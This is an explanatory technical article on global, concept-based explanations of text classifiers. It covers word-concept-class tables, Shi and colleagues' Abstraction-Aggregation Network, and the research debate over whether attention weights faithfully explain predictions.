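# Global explanations of text classifiers through learned links between tokens, concepts and classes

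## What a global explanation of a text classifier is

A text classifier is a program that assigns a document a label from a fixed list. Online shops use classifiers to separate positive reviews from negative ones, and news services use them to sort articles by topic. AG News, a common test dataset, contains short news articles with four labels: World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. A global explanation describes how a classifier assigns labels across a whole dataset like this one, rather than why it labeled one particular article Sports.

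One family of global explanations uses a three-column diagram, with words on the left, classes on the right and a small number of concepts between them. Concepts are recurring properties of texts, such as "job titles in sport". Lines with learned weights connect the words to the concepts and the concepts to the classes. These diagrams are appealing because they replace a network of perhaps a hundred million parameters with a page of lines. Whether the lines describe what the network computes is less clear, and depends a good deal on the method used to produce them.

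### From text to label

Most of the classifiers that people want to explain today are Transformers, neural networks that update their representation of a text layer by layer. The network first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. Every layer then updates each token's vector through an operation called attention. For each token, attention assigns weights that sum to 1 to the tokens in the text, averages their vectors using those weights, and adds the result to the token's existing vector. The vectors at each layer are called hidden states. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) examines an AG News classifier in which each hidden state has 768 numbers.

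A label applies to the whole text, so the classifier has to combine many hidden states into one vector. In the usual design, described in *Corpus-level and Concept-based Explanations for Interpretable Document Classification* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), an encoder produces the hidden states, a pooling step combines them into a document vector, and a final component computes the class scores from that vector. Some models average the hidden states. BERT, a Transformer that many text classifiers are built on, uses the hidden state of a special marker at the start of the text, and GPT-2 uses that of the final token.

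The last component gives one raw score per class, the logit $z_k$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit leaves them unchanged. With two classes, if one logit is 3 higher than the other, its class has a probability of about 95%, whether the logits are 2.5 and −0.5 or 103 and 100.

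### Local and global, built in and post-hoc

*A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes local explanations, which justify one prediction on one input, from global explanations, which describe how the predictive process works independently of any particular input. Of the 50 papers reviewed, 46 offered local explanations, typically a heat map that colours words by importance. That count somewhat overstates the imbalance because the survey deliberately looked for work that justifies predictions.

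Combining local explanations does not necessarily produce a global one. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a loan model in which an applicant's income may be enough to settle one decision but have low relevance across all applicants, because outcomes depend on how features combine. A global explanation can also expose an error that local ones miss. In *Interpreto*, a software library for explaining language models, Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) describe someone debugging an emotion classifier whose predictions are often wrong, even though the highlighted words in each text look sensible. A list of important concepts per class suggests that the classifier separates "fear" and "sadness" poorly, and further checks show that the errors occur because two data sources numbered the classes differently.

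The other axis is where the explanation comes from. A self-explaining model, such as a decision tree, produces its explanation as it predicts, while a post-hoc explanation requires an additional operation on a trained model. In a diagram of concepts, if the designer built the concepts into the classifier, the weights on the right-hand lines can be the numbers it multiplies to score a class. If an analyst extracted the concepts after training, the weights are estimates, and errors in them don't affect how the classifier works.

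### The case where a table is enough

For one old and still useful kind of classifier, none of this is difficult. A linear bag-of-words classifier ignores word order and works from counts. As O'Connor (2024), in *Logistic Regression for Text Classification*, sets it out for students, the model has one weight for each pair of a word and a class, and it chooses the class with the highest score. With $n_w$ for the number of times word $w$ occurs in the text, $\theta_{w,k}$ for its weight for class $k$, and $b_k$ for a constant that many versions add, the score is

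$$z_k = b_k + \sum_w n_w\,\theta_{w,k}$$

The table of weights $\theta$ is already a global explanation. Sorting the Sports column from highest to lowest weight lists first the words that raise the Sports score most. The same table gives the local explanation of any text when the rows for the words in the text are multiplied by their counts. The global and local explanations agree exactly because both consist of the terms of one sum. Other models can provide similar explanations. A Tsetlin machine classifies with logical clauses instead of a weighted sum of words, and *Loss-Guided Tsetlin Machines* (2026) adds up the weighted clauses of each class to find the words that count for and against it.

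Linear classifiers are a reasonable choice for some tasks. In *LLMs or Naive Bayes?*, Sada, Mishin and colleagues (2026) trained several classifiers on 10,000 AG News articles. Logistic regression on word and word-pair frequencies got 88.4% right, DistilBERT (a small Transformer) got 90.6%, and a language model with 27 billion parameters, given no training examples, got 89.0%. Safety filtering can depend on word choice almost as much as news classification does. In *Baszta* (2026), a project on a Polish safety classifier, logistic regression scored 0.868 and the fine-tuned Transformer scored 0.911 on text similar to the training data.

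The accuracy gap is larger for sentiment. On Amazon reviews, Sada and colleagues measured 88.7% for the transparent model, 93.5% for DistilBERT and 97.2% for a larger fine-tuned model. *A thorough benchmark of automatic text classification* (Cunha, Rocha and Gonçalves, 2025) compared twelve methods on 22 datasets and found the same pattern. On the SST2 sentiment data, logistic regression scored 79.1 and the Transformer RoBERTa 93.2, while on one collection of scientific abstracts, logistic regression scored higher than RoBERTa. Using a transparent model sacrifices more accuracy when meaning depends on how words combine than when individual words reveal the topic.

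### Why a Transformer has no such table

A Transformer also has many weights, but none of them is the weight of *coach* for the class Sports. A token's contribution depends on its hidden state, which depends on the rest of the text.

*Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that a slightly simplified Transformer cannot behave exactly like a word table, so no such table can be recovered exactly from its outputs. The only exceptions are trivial cases in which the output is constant or the first token determines it. The proof compares texts that consist of the same token once, twice and three times. In an additive model, each occurrence adds its weight to the score, so the score changes by the same amount at every step. In the Transformer, attention weights sum to 1, so attention returns an average, and the average of identical vectors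 is the same vector however many there are. The output therefore does not change.

The proof extends to several layers, but it leaves out positional embeddings, which real Transformers add to the token vectors to encode word order. In principle, these could let a network distinguish the repeated texts. To test whether trained networks do this, Leemann and colleagues built an artificial dataset from a vocabulary of ten words with known weights, trained unmodified models on it, and fed them the word "perfect" over and over. The outputs barely changed with the repetition. On film reviews, too, BERT's score for two passages joined together differed from the sum of its scores for the separate passages, whereas a linear model's score would equal that sum.

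This rules out an exact table but not a rough one. Leemann and colleagues fitted a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the classifier, with two numbers per token. The value is the score the token would produce alone, and the importance determines how much weight the token gets when it appears with others. Across three Transformers, the values had a rank correlation of 0.62 to 0.69 with the word weights of a simple linear classifier on the same film reviews. Words that lean positive in a word table mostly lean positive in the network too, but the table cannot show how large their effect is in a given sentence.

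Analysts can also build a table from local explanations. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (2023) defines a global summary as any function that gives each word and class a number. One such function takes all documents that received a given class and computes, for each word, the share of its occurrences that a local explanation method picked out as decisive. The resulting table looks like $\theta$, but its entries are averages over contexts, which the classifier never computes when it scores a text.

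### Why people group words into concepts

Even an exact table of weights can be too large to be of much use to a reader. Cunha and colleagues count 39,837 distinct terms in AG News, so a table covering its four classes has 159,348 weights. Their version of 20 Newsgroups, a set of forum posts on 20 topics, has 97,401 terms, which gives nearly two million weights. The lecture slides *Dimensions of Interpretability* note that a weighted sum is a simple structure but can still be hard to interpret when it has many features.

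The obvious remedy is to show the top of each column, and readers then tend to group the words themselves. Shi and colleagues list *player*, *basketball*, *coach*, *nhl*, *golf* and *nba* as keywords for Sports. These fall into roles (player, coach), games (basketball, golf) and leagues (nba, nhl). Readers learn more about the classifier from these three groups than from six separate words. The groups also suggest what to check, such as whether the classifier would treat an unfamiliar league as evidence for Sports.

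There is also a linguistic reason for grouping. *SelfExplain*, a classifier that explains its predictions as it makes them, uses phrases as its concepts because the meaning of language is compositional (*SelfExplain*, 2021), so single words are often the wrong unit. Kerrigan and colleagues likewise consider single tokens too granular for a higher-level understanding of a model. One feature they extracted from their AG News classifier activates on tokens in descriptions of sports statistics. No fixed list of words defines that feature, because a number may be a goal tally in one article and a share price in another.

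Authors define concepts differently. In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) use the word for a human-understandable description of a pattern that a model has learned to represent, such as words that start with "anti-" or names of capital cities. Poché and colleagues tie their concepts to a practical test of understanding. Someone who can predict which concepts are active in a text, and then predict the output from those concepts, can simulate the classifier and in that sense understands it.

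### The two tables

That test has two steps, and each corresponds to a table. The first table, $A$, has a row for every token and a column for every concept, and its entries are the token-concept links. The second, $W$, has a row for every concept and a column for every class, and its entries are the concept-class weights. In the simplest version the activation of a concept in a text is the sum of the links of the text's tokens, and the logit of a class is the sum of the activations times their weights:

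$$c_j = \sum_{t} A_{t,j}, \qquad z_k = \sum_j c_j\,W_{j,k} = \sum_t (AW)_{t,k}$$

Here $t$ runs over the tokens of the text, with repeats. The product $AW$ in the right-hand expression is again a table with one number per token and class, the token's implied weight for that class.

This example uses two concepts, *sport roles* and *finance*, and two classes, Sports and Business. *Sport roles* has weight 2 for Sports and −1 for Business, while *finance* has weight −1 for Sports and 2 for Business. The results for four tokens are as follows.

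| Token | Link to sport roles | Link to finance | Implied weight, Sports | Implied weight, Business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coach | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| player | 0.8 | 0 | 1.6 | −0.8 |
| bank | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| manager | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The text "coach manager" has activation 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 for *sport roles* and 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 for *finance*. Its Sports logit is 1.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 and its Business logit is −1.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = −0.5. The difference is 3, so Sports gets a probability of about 95%. "Manager" alone gives both classes a logit of 0.5, so they tie.

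"Coach" alone also gives Sports a lead of 3. Adding "manager" raises both logits by 0.5, so the probabilities don't change, even though the word has visible links to both concepts. A line in the diagram shows that a token feeds a concept, but whether the token affects the class probabilities depends on the whole path to the classes.

The example also shows two meanings of "importance". Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, treat the weight as a concept's global importance for a class, and the weight times the activation as its local importance in one input. *Sport roles* has a global importance of 2 for Sports and a local importance of 3 in "coach manager".

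fastText, a widely used classifier presented in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (Joulin, Grave and colleagues, 2016), has this form. It looks up a short vector for each word in one table, averages the vectors over the text, and multiplies the average by a second table to get the logits. (The toy example sums the vectors, but averaging them makes the logits independent of the text's length.) With ten numbers per word, fastText reached 91.5% accuracy on AG News. Those ten numbers are not concepts, though, because training sets them to reduce error and does nothing to give any of them a meaning that a reader could name.

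The middle layer also doesn't give a linear classifier any extra power. Any fastText classifier for $N$ classes has an equivalent with $N$ numbers per word (*Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier*, 2017), so a plain word-class table can do the same job. The reason to put concepts in the middle of such a model is to make it easier to read. With 20 concepts and four classes, $W$ has only 80 entries, which a reader can read in full, and the top words of each column give a reader a sense of $A$. However, the two tables are not unique, since many different pairs have the same product.

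Few explanations of Transformers follow the formula exactly. Some take the links from attention weights, and others compute activations from hidden states, so a token's link varies with context and the printed $A$ summarizes its values across contexts. The middle layer can also come from outside the classifier. *ProToMEx* turns inputs and predicted labels into artificial documents, fits a topic model to them, and explains a class by the topics most strongly tied to its label (*ProToMEx*, 2026). Each topic is a weighted list of feature values. The diagrams have much the same shape across these methods, but their numbers relate to the classifier's arithmetic in different ways.

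### What a reader should ask of the diagram

Any such diagram, however it was produced, therefore raises the questions of whether the concepts match their names, whether the classifier uses them, and whether the summary holds for individual texts.

A learned unit is usually named last, when a person or a language model looks at the texts in which it is most active and writes a label for it. A unit labelled "sport roles" might actually respond to any noun that refers to a person, and have been most active on coaches only because the sample was full of match reports. Feldhus and Kopf report that labels written by language models tend to be too broad and change with the wording of the prompt. Labels can also be wrong for concepts that somebody defined in advance. In a test on photographs, Aysel and colleagues found that the concepts a model ranked as most important for an image were often not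 present in the image.

A concept can be readable in a classifier's hidden states without playing any part in its predictions. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) raises this point about probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect a property in a network's activations. What a probe detects may be a mere correlation. Suppose a classifier assigns Sports to any article with a match score. Articles with scores also mention coaches, so a pair of tables fitted to the classifier's predictions could give *sport roles* a large weight and reproduce nearly all of its labels, even though deleting every mention of a coach would not change any label.

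A row in the table may not describe any individual text. For example, "manager" may fully activate *sport roles* and not *finance* in half of the articles, and do the opposite in the other half. Its links then average 0.5 and 0.5, and the table predicts a tie for the word. But with the weights above, the classifier gives Sports 95% in half of the articles and Business 95% in the other half. Kerrigan and colleagues ran into this problem in practice. When a user copies a snippet that activates a feature and tests it alone, the activations may not match, because words outside the snippet influenced the original activations.

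### Faithful or merely plausible

These faults may not be visible in the explanation itself. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. Discussions of explanation often conflate the two, but an explanation can have either without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg consider high plausibility with low faithfulness possibly the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes that the explanation shows how the model actually reached that prediction.

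Human judgement of an explanation's quality is not evidence that the explanation is faithful, because people who could tell by looking how the model had decided would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the problem with an invented system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. A follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), describes plausibility as how convincing an explanation is, regardless of whether it is faithful.

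Concept diagrams are especially easy to confuse in this way because their makers choose concepts and names that are easy to understand. A line from *sport roles* to Sports looks right to anyone who knows what sport is, whatever the classifier does. The diagram still needs checking when the concepts are built into the classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs verifying like any other, citing attention weights, which researchers had accepted as built-in explanations until later work cast doubt on them.

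They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simpler than the model loses information, so some input will always show a mismatch, and a single counterexample proves little. It is more useful to establish how faithful an explanation is, for which task and on which kinds of text. A pair of tables might be accurate enough for sorting news by topic but badly misleading for film reviews.

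## Linking words, concepts and classes through attention weights

Many classifiers already compute an attention weight for each token, which looks like an importance score, so an explanation can print it directly. Shi and colleagues built a classifier around this idea, the Abstraction-Aggregation Network, which groups words into concepts as it trains. They then summed its attention weights over a training set to link words to concepts and concepts to classes. The classifier multiplies by the weights between words and concepts but not by the scores between concepts and classes, which limits what the resulting tables can show.

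### Attention as a pooling step

Attention pooling forms the document vector as a weighted average of the hidden states, with weights that depend on the text. During training, the network learns a vector $g$ of the same length as a hidden state. For each token $t$ it computes the dot product of $g$ and the hidden state $h_t$ (it multiplies matching entries and adds the results), and a softmax over the tokens turns these scores into weights:

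$$u_t = g^\top h_t, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{u_t}}{\sum_\tau e^{u_\tau}}, \qquad v = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

The final component computes the scores of all classes from $v$. A heat map of the text colours each word by its $\alpha_t$.

Shi and colleagues found heat maps unsatisfactory, partly because readers can easily find texts in which the attention weight falls on punctuation or on words like "the". A heat map also covers only one text and doesn't group words into broader concepts.

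### The Abstraction-Aggregation Network

The network replaces the single vector $g$ with $K$ of them, one for each attention unit. Unit $k$ has its own vector $g_k$ and gives every token of the text a weight:

$$\alpha_{k,t} = \frac{e^{g_k^\top h_t}}{\sum_\tau e^{g_k^\top h_\tau}}, \qquad v_k = \sum_t \alpha_{k,t}\, h_t$$

A dot product is larger when two vectors point in similar directions, so $g_k$ works like the centre of a cluster of hidden states, and tokens close to that centre get most of the unit's weight. Shi and colleagues treat each cluster as a concept. With ten units and 768-dimensional hidden states, this layer adds 7,680 parameters to BERT's 110 million.

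A further attention layer then weighs the units. It passes each $v_k$ through a small learned transformation, scores the result, and applies a softmax over the units, which gives each unit a weight $\beta_k$. The document vector is the weighted sum of the units' vectors, and by substitution it is also a weighted sum of hidden states:

$$v^{\text{doc}} = \sum_k \beta_k v_k = \sum_t \Big(\sum_k \beta_k\,\alpha_{k,t}\Big) h_t$$

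The expression in brackets is the combined weight of token $t$. For example, suppose one unit gives the words of "coach praises bank" weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, another gives them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and the units themselves have weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The combined weight of "coach" is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52. "Praises" gets 0.14 and "bank" 0.34.

The network adds the units' vectors before it computes any class score, rather than using a table of concept-class weights like the $W$ of the simple two-table model. The weight $\beta_k$ controls how much of $v_k$ enters that sum, whichever class $v_k$ supports. If the final component were linear, with a vector $\theta_l$ for class $l$, unit $k$ would contribute $\beta_k\,(\theta_l^\top v_k)$ to the logit for class $l$. The factor in brackets differs between classes and can be negative, but Shi and colleagues use only $\beta_k$ in their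 published concept scores. Their final component also has a hidden layer that sets negative values to zero, so its logits don't split exactly into one term per unit.

Left alone, several units might learn the same cluster. To discourage this, Shi and colleagues add a diversity penalty to the training objective. For each text they put the word weights into a matrix $A$, with a row for each token and a column for each unit, and compute

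$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{K}\,\lVert A^\top A - I \rVert_F$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The off-diagonal entries of $A^\top A$ measure how far two units overlap. The diagonal entries are each unit's sum of squared weights, which reaches 1 only when the unit puts all its weight on one token. The penalty therefore spreads the units over different tokens and also narrows each unit to very few tokens per text. In the example above it is 0.31, and it would rise to 0.52 if the second unit copied the first.

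The other safeguard is dropout on the unit weights. Training can settle on a solution in which one $\beta_k$ is close to 1 and the rest close to 0. Setting randomly chosen unit weights to zero during training makes the network use the other units too. The rate has to stay low (Shi and colleagues used 0.02 for their explanations), because at high rates the remaining units learn to duplicate the keywords of the dropped ones. Without dropout, one unit took 0.82 of the weight on Sports articles and the next took 0.09. The dominant unit mixed player positions, sports and events, while a unit with almost no weight collected first names such as Dustin and Antonio.

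### From one text to a whole corpus

To get a global explanation, Shi and colleagues add up the attention weights over the training set. Let $C_l$ be the training texts to which the classifier assigned label $l$. They use the predicted label rather than the true one, since the aim is to explain the classifier. With $N(w)$ for the number of times word $w$ occurs in the whole training set, the score of the word for the class is

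$$p(w \mid l) = \frac{\sum_{d \in C_l}\,\sum_{t:\,w_t = w} \alpha_t^{d}}{N(w) + \gamma}$$

where $\alpha_t^d$ is the combined weight of token $t$ in text $d$. Dividing by $N(w)$ holds down common words and punctuation, and the constant $\gamma$, which Shi and colleagues set to 1,000, holds down rare ones. The concept version uses the weights of a single unit, and averages the unit weights separately:

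$$p(w \mid c_k, l) = \frac{\sum_{d \in C_l}\,\sum_{t:\,w_t = w} \alpha_{k,t}^{d}}{N(w) + \gamma}, \qquad p(c_k \mid l) = \frac{1}{|C_l|}\sum_{d \in C_l} \beta_k^{d}$$

The paper's version of the last formula divides by the size of the whole training set instead of $|C_l|$. With five equally common classes, the concept scores of each class would then sum to about 0.2. The published scores sum to 0.95 for Business and 0.98 for Sports, so they look like averages over the texts of each class.

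Despite the notation, these are scores, not probabilities, since the word scores of a class need not sum to 1. Shi and colleagues also write $p(w \mid l)$ as the sum over concepts of $p(w \mid c_k, l)\,p(c_k \mid l)$. This equation holds for probabilities but does not follow from their definitions. The word score multiplies within each text and then adds the products, whereas the sum over concepts multiplies two totals. The results match only if a unit's weight in a text is unrelated to the weight it gives the word there.

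The class enters all of these formulas in one place, the choice of texts to add up. The network computes a single set of attention weights for each text before it has a score for any class, and the predicted label then decides which group the text joins. If $w$ occurs $n_l(w)$ times in the texts of group $l$, with a mean weight of $\bar\alpha_l(w)$, its score is

$$p(w \mid l) = \bar\alpha_l(w)\,\frac{n_l(w)}{N(w) + \gamma}$$

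For a common word, the fraction is roughly the share of its occurrences that fall in texts with that label, which anyone with the predicted labels could count without looking inside the network. Suppose a word occurs 4,000 times, 3,600 of them in Sports articles and 200 in Business articles, with a mean weight of 0.05 in both. Its score is 0.036 for Sports and 0.002 for Business. The Sports score is 18 times the Business score, even though the word's mean attention weight is the same in both classes.

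Attention weights also have no sign. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, compared several explanations of one sentiment prediction. All ranked the word "questionable" highly, but only LIME and one other explanation, which was also not an attention map, marked it as negative. LIME fits a small linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text. When a positive review contains a criticism that receives high attention, the formulas above therefore add the weight of that criticism to the positive class.

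### What the tables contained

Shi and colleagues ran their experiments around 2020, with encoders of up to 125 million parameters. They used three datasets: 50,000 news articles from Newsroom, in five equally sized categories taken from the articles' web addresses; 50,000 film reviews from IMDB; and 40,000 Amazon reviews of beauty products. They held out a tenth of each dataset for testing. The table gives test accuracy in percent with ordinary attention pooling and with the new network, using ten concepts and a dropout rate of 0.02. Longformer is a Transformer designed for long texts.

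| Encoder and pooling | Newsroom | IMDB | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, plain attention | 92.28 | 92.60 | 93.72 |
| BERT, ten concepts | 92.14 | 92.14 | 93.58 |
| Longformer, plain attention | 92.04 | 93.74 | 94.50 |
| Longformer, ten concepts | 91.64 | 92.86 | 93.75 |

Adding the concepts reduced BERT's accuracy very little. On Newsroom, the drop was equivalent to about seven more misclassified articles in a test set of 5,000. Longformer's accuracy fell more, by up to 0.88 points on IMDB.

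The units have the same numbers in every class, so readers can compare the concept tables for Business and Sports side by side. Each list shows a few of the ten words that Shi and colleagues print.

| Unit | Business score | Business words | Sports score | Sports words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.173 | inc, corp, massachusetts, boston | 0.119 | jr, fox, espn, boston |
| 1 | 0.168 | economy, retailer, company, startup | 0.176 | quarterback, player, striker, champion |
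| 7 | 0.151 | biotechnology, banking, tech, startup | 0.165 | nhl, mets, soccer, nets |
| 6 | 0.124 | economic, health, banking, finance | 0.147 | tennis, sports, soccer, golf |
| 4 | 0.107 | financial, economic, banking, auto | 0.139 | baseball, basketball, nba, nfl |
| 9 | 0.086 | boston, massachusetts, cambridge | 0.060 | philadelphia, indianapolis, boston |
| 5 | 0.056 | dashes, itunes, inc | 0.055 | apostrophes, a dash, newcomers |
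| 2 | 0.054 | economist, executive, spokesman | 0.100 | coach, manager, commissioner |
| 3 | 0.026 | dashes, a bracket, the | 0.022 | apostrophes, a bracket, the |
| 10 | 0.000 | a dash, comment, insurance | 0.000 | a full stop, finishes, gymnastics |

Some of the units are easy to name. Unit 9 collects place names in both classes, and unit 2 collects occupations. The network learned these clusters while learning to classify, without any concept labels. Units 4, 6 and 7 are harder to tell apart because they share many words. The diversity penalty doesn't prevent this overlap because it works on one text at a time. Two units can select different finance words in every article and still end up with nearly the same list over the whole corpus.

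Shi and colleagues call units 3, 5 and 10 meaningless, and conclude that such concepts have the least influence and subject terms the most. The table mostly fits this, but in Business, unit 5 (punctuation) scores slightly higher than unit 2 (occupations). In one article they examine separately, unit 5 has a weight of 0.103, and 0.96 of that weight falls on a single special character.

The two classes also have very similar scores. The largest gap is 0.054, for unit 8, and a reader would struggle to tell from the scores alone which column belonged to Sports. Almost all the differences between the classes are in the word lists. This is expected of scores that measure how much the network uses a unit, regardless of which class the unit supports.

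The word lists exposed problems in the data. The top words for Business included *boston*, *massachusetts*, *cambridge* and *somerville*, and Shi and colleagues found that many of the business articles came from *The Boston Globe*. In the separately examined article, about an investment firm's advertising campaign, units 8 and 9 alone gave "boston" about 0.21 of the article's total weight. For positive film reviews, the top five words included the digits 8, 7 and 9, because reviewers write things like "8 out of 10". Anyone can confirm these patterns in the texts, so the lists are useful for auditing a dataset even if attention is a poor guide to the classifier.

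### Do the attended words reproduce the predictions?

Shi and colleagues go further and describe the links between keywords and predictions as causal. They support this claim with a consistency test that uses a naive Bayes classifier, which treats the words of a text as independent evidence for a class. For each label, the classifier looks up $p(w \mid l)$ for the five words with the highest attention weights in a new text, adds a constant of 1.0 or 1.2 to each value, and multiplies the results. It then picks the label with the largest product. They reason that if the classifier usually picks the same label as the network, the attended words must be important to the network's predictions.

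| Network with ten concepts (BERT) | Newsroom | IMDB | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with naive Bayes | 84.4% | 85.5% | 84.7% |
| Network's error rate where they agree | 5.6% | 5.1% | 4.5% |
| Network's error rate where they disagree | 20.2% | 21.2% | 16.0% |

BERT with plain attention gave similar results, with 84 to 86% agreement between the two classifiers and error rates of 16 to 22% where they disagreed. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning that the network may be wrong. On Newsroom, the 16% of articles where they disagreed contained 40% of the network's errors.

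Agreement is much weaker evidence for causal links. Two classifiers that are both usually right will usually agree, whatever each relies on. The IMDB figures imply that the naive Bayes classifier was about 84% accurate. A different classifier with that accuracy, whose errors were independent of the network's, would have agreed with the network on about 79% of the reviews. The observed agreement of 85.5% is not much higher, and some texts are hard for every classifier, which also raises agreement. Shi and colleagues report no comparison with five words chosen in another way, such as the five most typical of one class by simple counts.

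The test also never changes an input. The attended words may only accompany whatever the network relies on, as the coaches do in articles with match scores, and naive Bayes would still reproduce the labels from those words. Ruling this out requires an intervention, such as an ablation that removes the attended words or concepts and checks whether the prediction changes.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

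When Shi and colleagues published, researchers were already arguing about whether attention weights explain anything. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights are explanations, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested this mainly on recurrent networks with an attention layer on top. These networks read a text word by word, in both directions, while carrying a running state.

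Jain and Wallace compared the ranking of words by attention with their rankings by two other measures. One was the gradient, which estimates how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word's input, and the other was how much the output changes when the word is left out. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation between attention and gradients averaged 0.37 on IMDB and only about 0.1 on posts about hockey and baseball.

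They then changed the attention weights of trained networks and left everything else fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often barely moved the prediction, even when the original weights had been concentrated on a few words. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01, and often found very different ones. In one negative film review, moving the attention from "waste" to "was" gave the same prediction. The exceptions included hospital notes on patients with diabetes, where a few specific terms decide the label and changing the attention did change the positive predictions.

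Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested only whether the weights correctly rank the inputs of the attention layer by importance, ignoring how the network had processed the words earlier. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the label changed. Removing the item with the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. But in 84 to 90% of texts neither removal changed the label, although these networks typically had ten or fewer sentences to weigh. When they removed items one after another until the label changed, ranking the items by gradient often took fewer removals than ranking them by attention. For every network with an encoder, the gradient ranking took fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. They concluded that attention is a noisy indicator of importance.

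Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) gave the main reply in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the weak correlations but objected to the altered weights. A network learns its attention layer together with its other parts, so swapping in arbitrary weights separately for each text may result in a model that training would never produce. They also argued that a prediction can have several valid explanations, and that attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation".

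Their own experiments offer some support to both sides. They first froze the attention at equal weights for all words. On AG News articles about world affairs and business, the F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the network hardly needed attention there. On IMDB it fell from 0.902 to 0.879. The AG News result raises a problem for concept tables of news topics, because a table can accurately describe a news classifier's attention even if that attention makes little difference to its labels. The same problem may affect tables for Newsroom, which is a similar task.

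Next, Wiegreffe and Pinter imposed the attention weights from the trained recurrent network on a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours. On IMDB, the simpler network scored 0.905 with these weights, 0.888 when it learned its own, and 0.863 with equal weights. The trained weights therefore carry information about which words matter for the task.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained complete rival networks to make the same predictions with different attention, which addressed their own objection to changing attention weights in isolation. They found such rivals, though the differences in attention were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found. An IMDB rival matched the original's accuracy while its attention differed by 0.41 on a scale with a maximum of 0.69. When they imposed a rival's weights on the simpler network, its IMDB score dropped to 0.700. This suggests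 that the original weights are better than arbitrary ones, but also that the predictions alone don't determine them. Word lists from two such networks could therefore differ considerably even though the networks assign nearly the same labels.

These alternative attention weights may be specific to some tasks. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) applied the same training procedure to question answering and to deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and it did not produce different attention. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) surveyed the debate in *Is Attention Explanation?* and found a similar division between tasks. Altering the attention considerably harms the model's predictions in tasks that relate two texts. When the input is a single text, as in most document classification, the attention layer can work more like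 a gate on each word, and its weights are less informative about the network's reasoning.

Bibal and colleagues also report work that weakens the case against attention. Neely and colleagues found that established explanation methods agree only slightly with one another, so low agreement with gradients is weak evidence against attention in particular. Work by Pruthi and colleagues, however, supports the case against attention. They trained classifiers that relied on gendered words such as pronouns, and penalized attention to those words. The classifiers kept using the words, but the attention maps did not reveal it. A corpus-level word list computed from such a classifier would also miss the bias, because it only adds up the same weights.

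### A hidden state is not a word

Part of the trouble is that attention pooling assigns weights to hidden states, while a heat map or word list shows the words at those positions. The encoder has already mixed information from the rest of the text into each hidden state.

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured this mixing in BERT, using gradients to estimate how much each input token contributes to each hidden state. The median contribution of a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, another token was the largest contributor in 30% of cases. Still, a learned linear map followed by a nearest-neighbour search recovered the original token from the last layer's hidden states 93% of the time. A position therefore retains information about the token that labels it, but most of what it contributes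 to the document vector comes from elsewhere in the text.

The earlier experiments fit this account. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent encoder with one that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients on IMDB rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. Serrano and Smith found that labels changed after far fewer removals when the encoder mixed only neighbouring words or none. Without an encoder, attention ranked words about as well as gradients did. Attention weights are more trustworthy as word scores when each hidden state mainly represents its own word.

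The Abstraction-Aggregation Network sits on top of BERT's last layer, where the hidden states mix information from different tokens most strongly. If a unit gives "boston" a large weight, the network may be using the city or facts about an investment firm that the encoder has stored at that position. The mixing also makes units with meaningless word lists harder to dismiss. A dash has no connection to business, but its hidden state may hold a summary of the sentence around it, so unit 5 could still matter. A large weight may also have no effect. Brunner and colleagues showed that part of an attention pattern inside a Transformer can cancel out and leave the output unchanged. In BERT's middle layers, this was true of the large weights on the marker that separates sentences.

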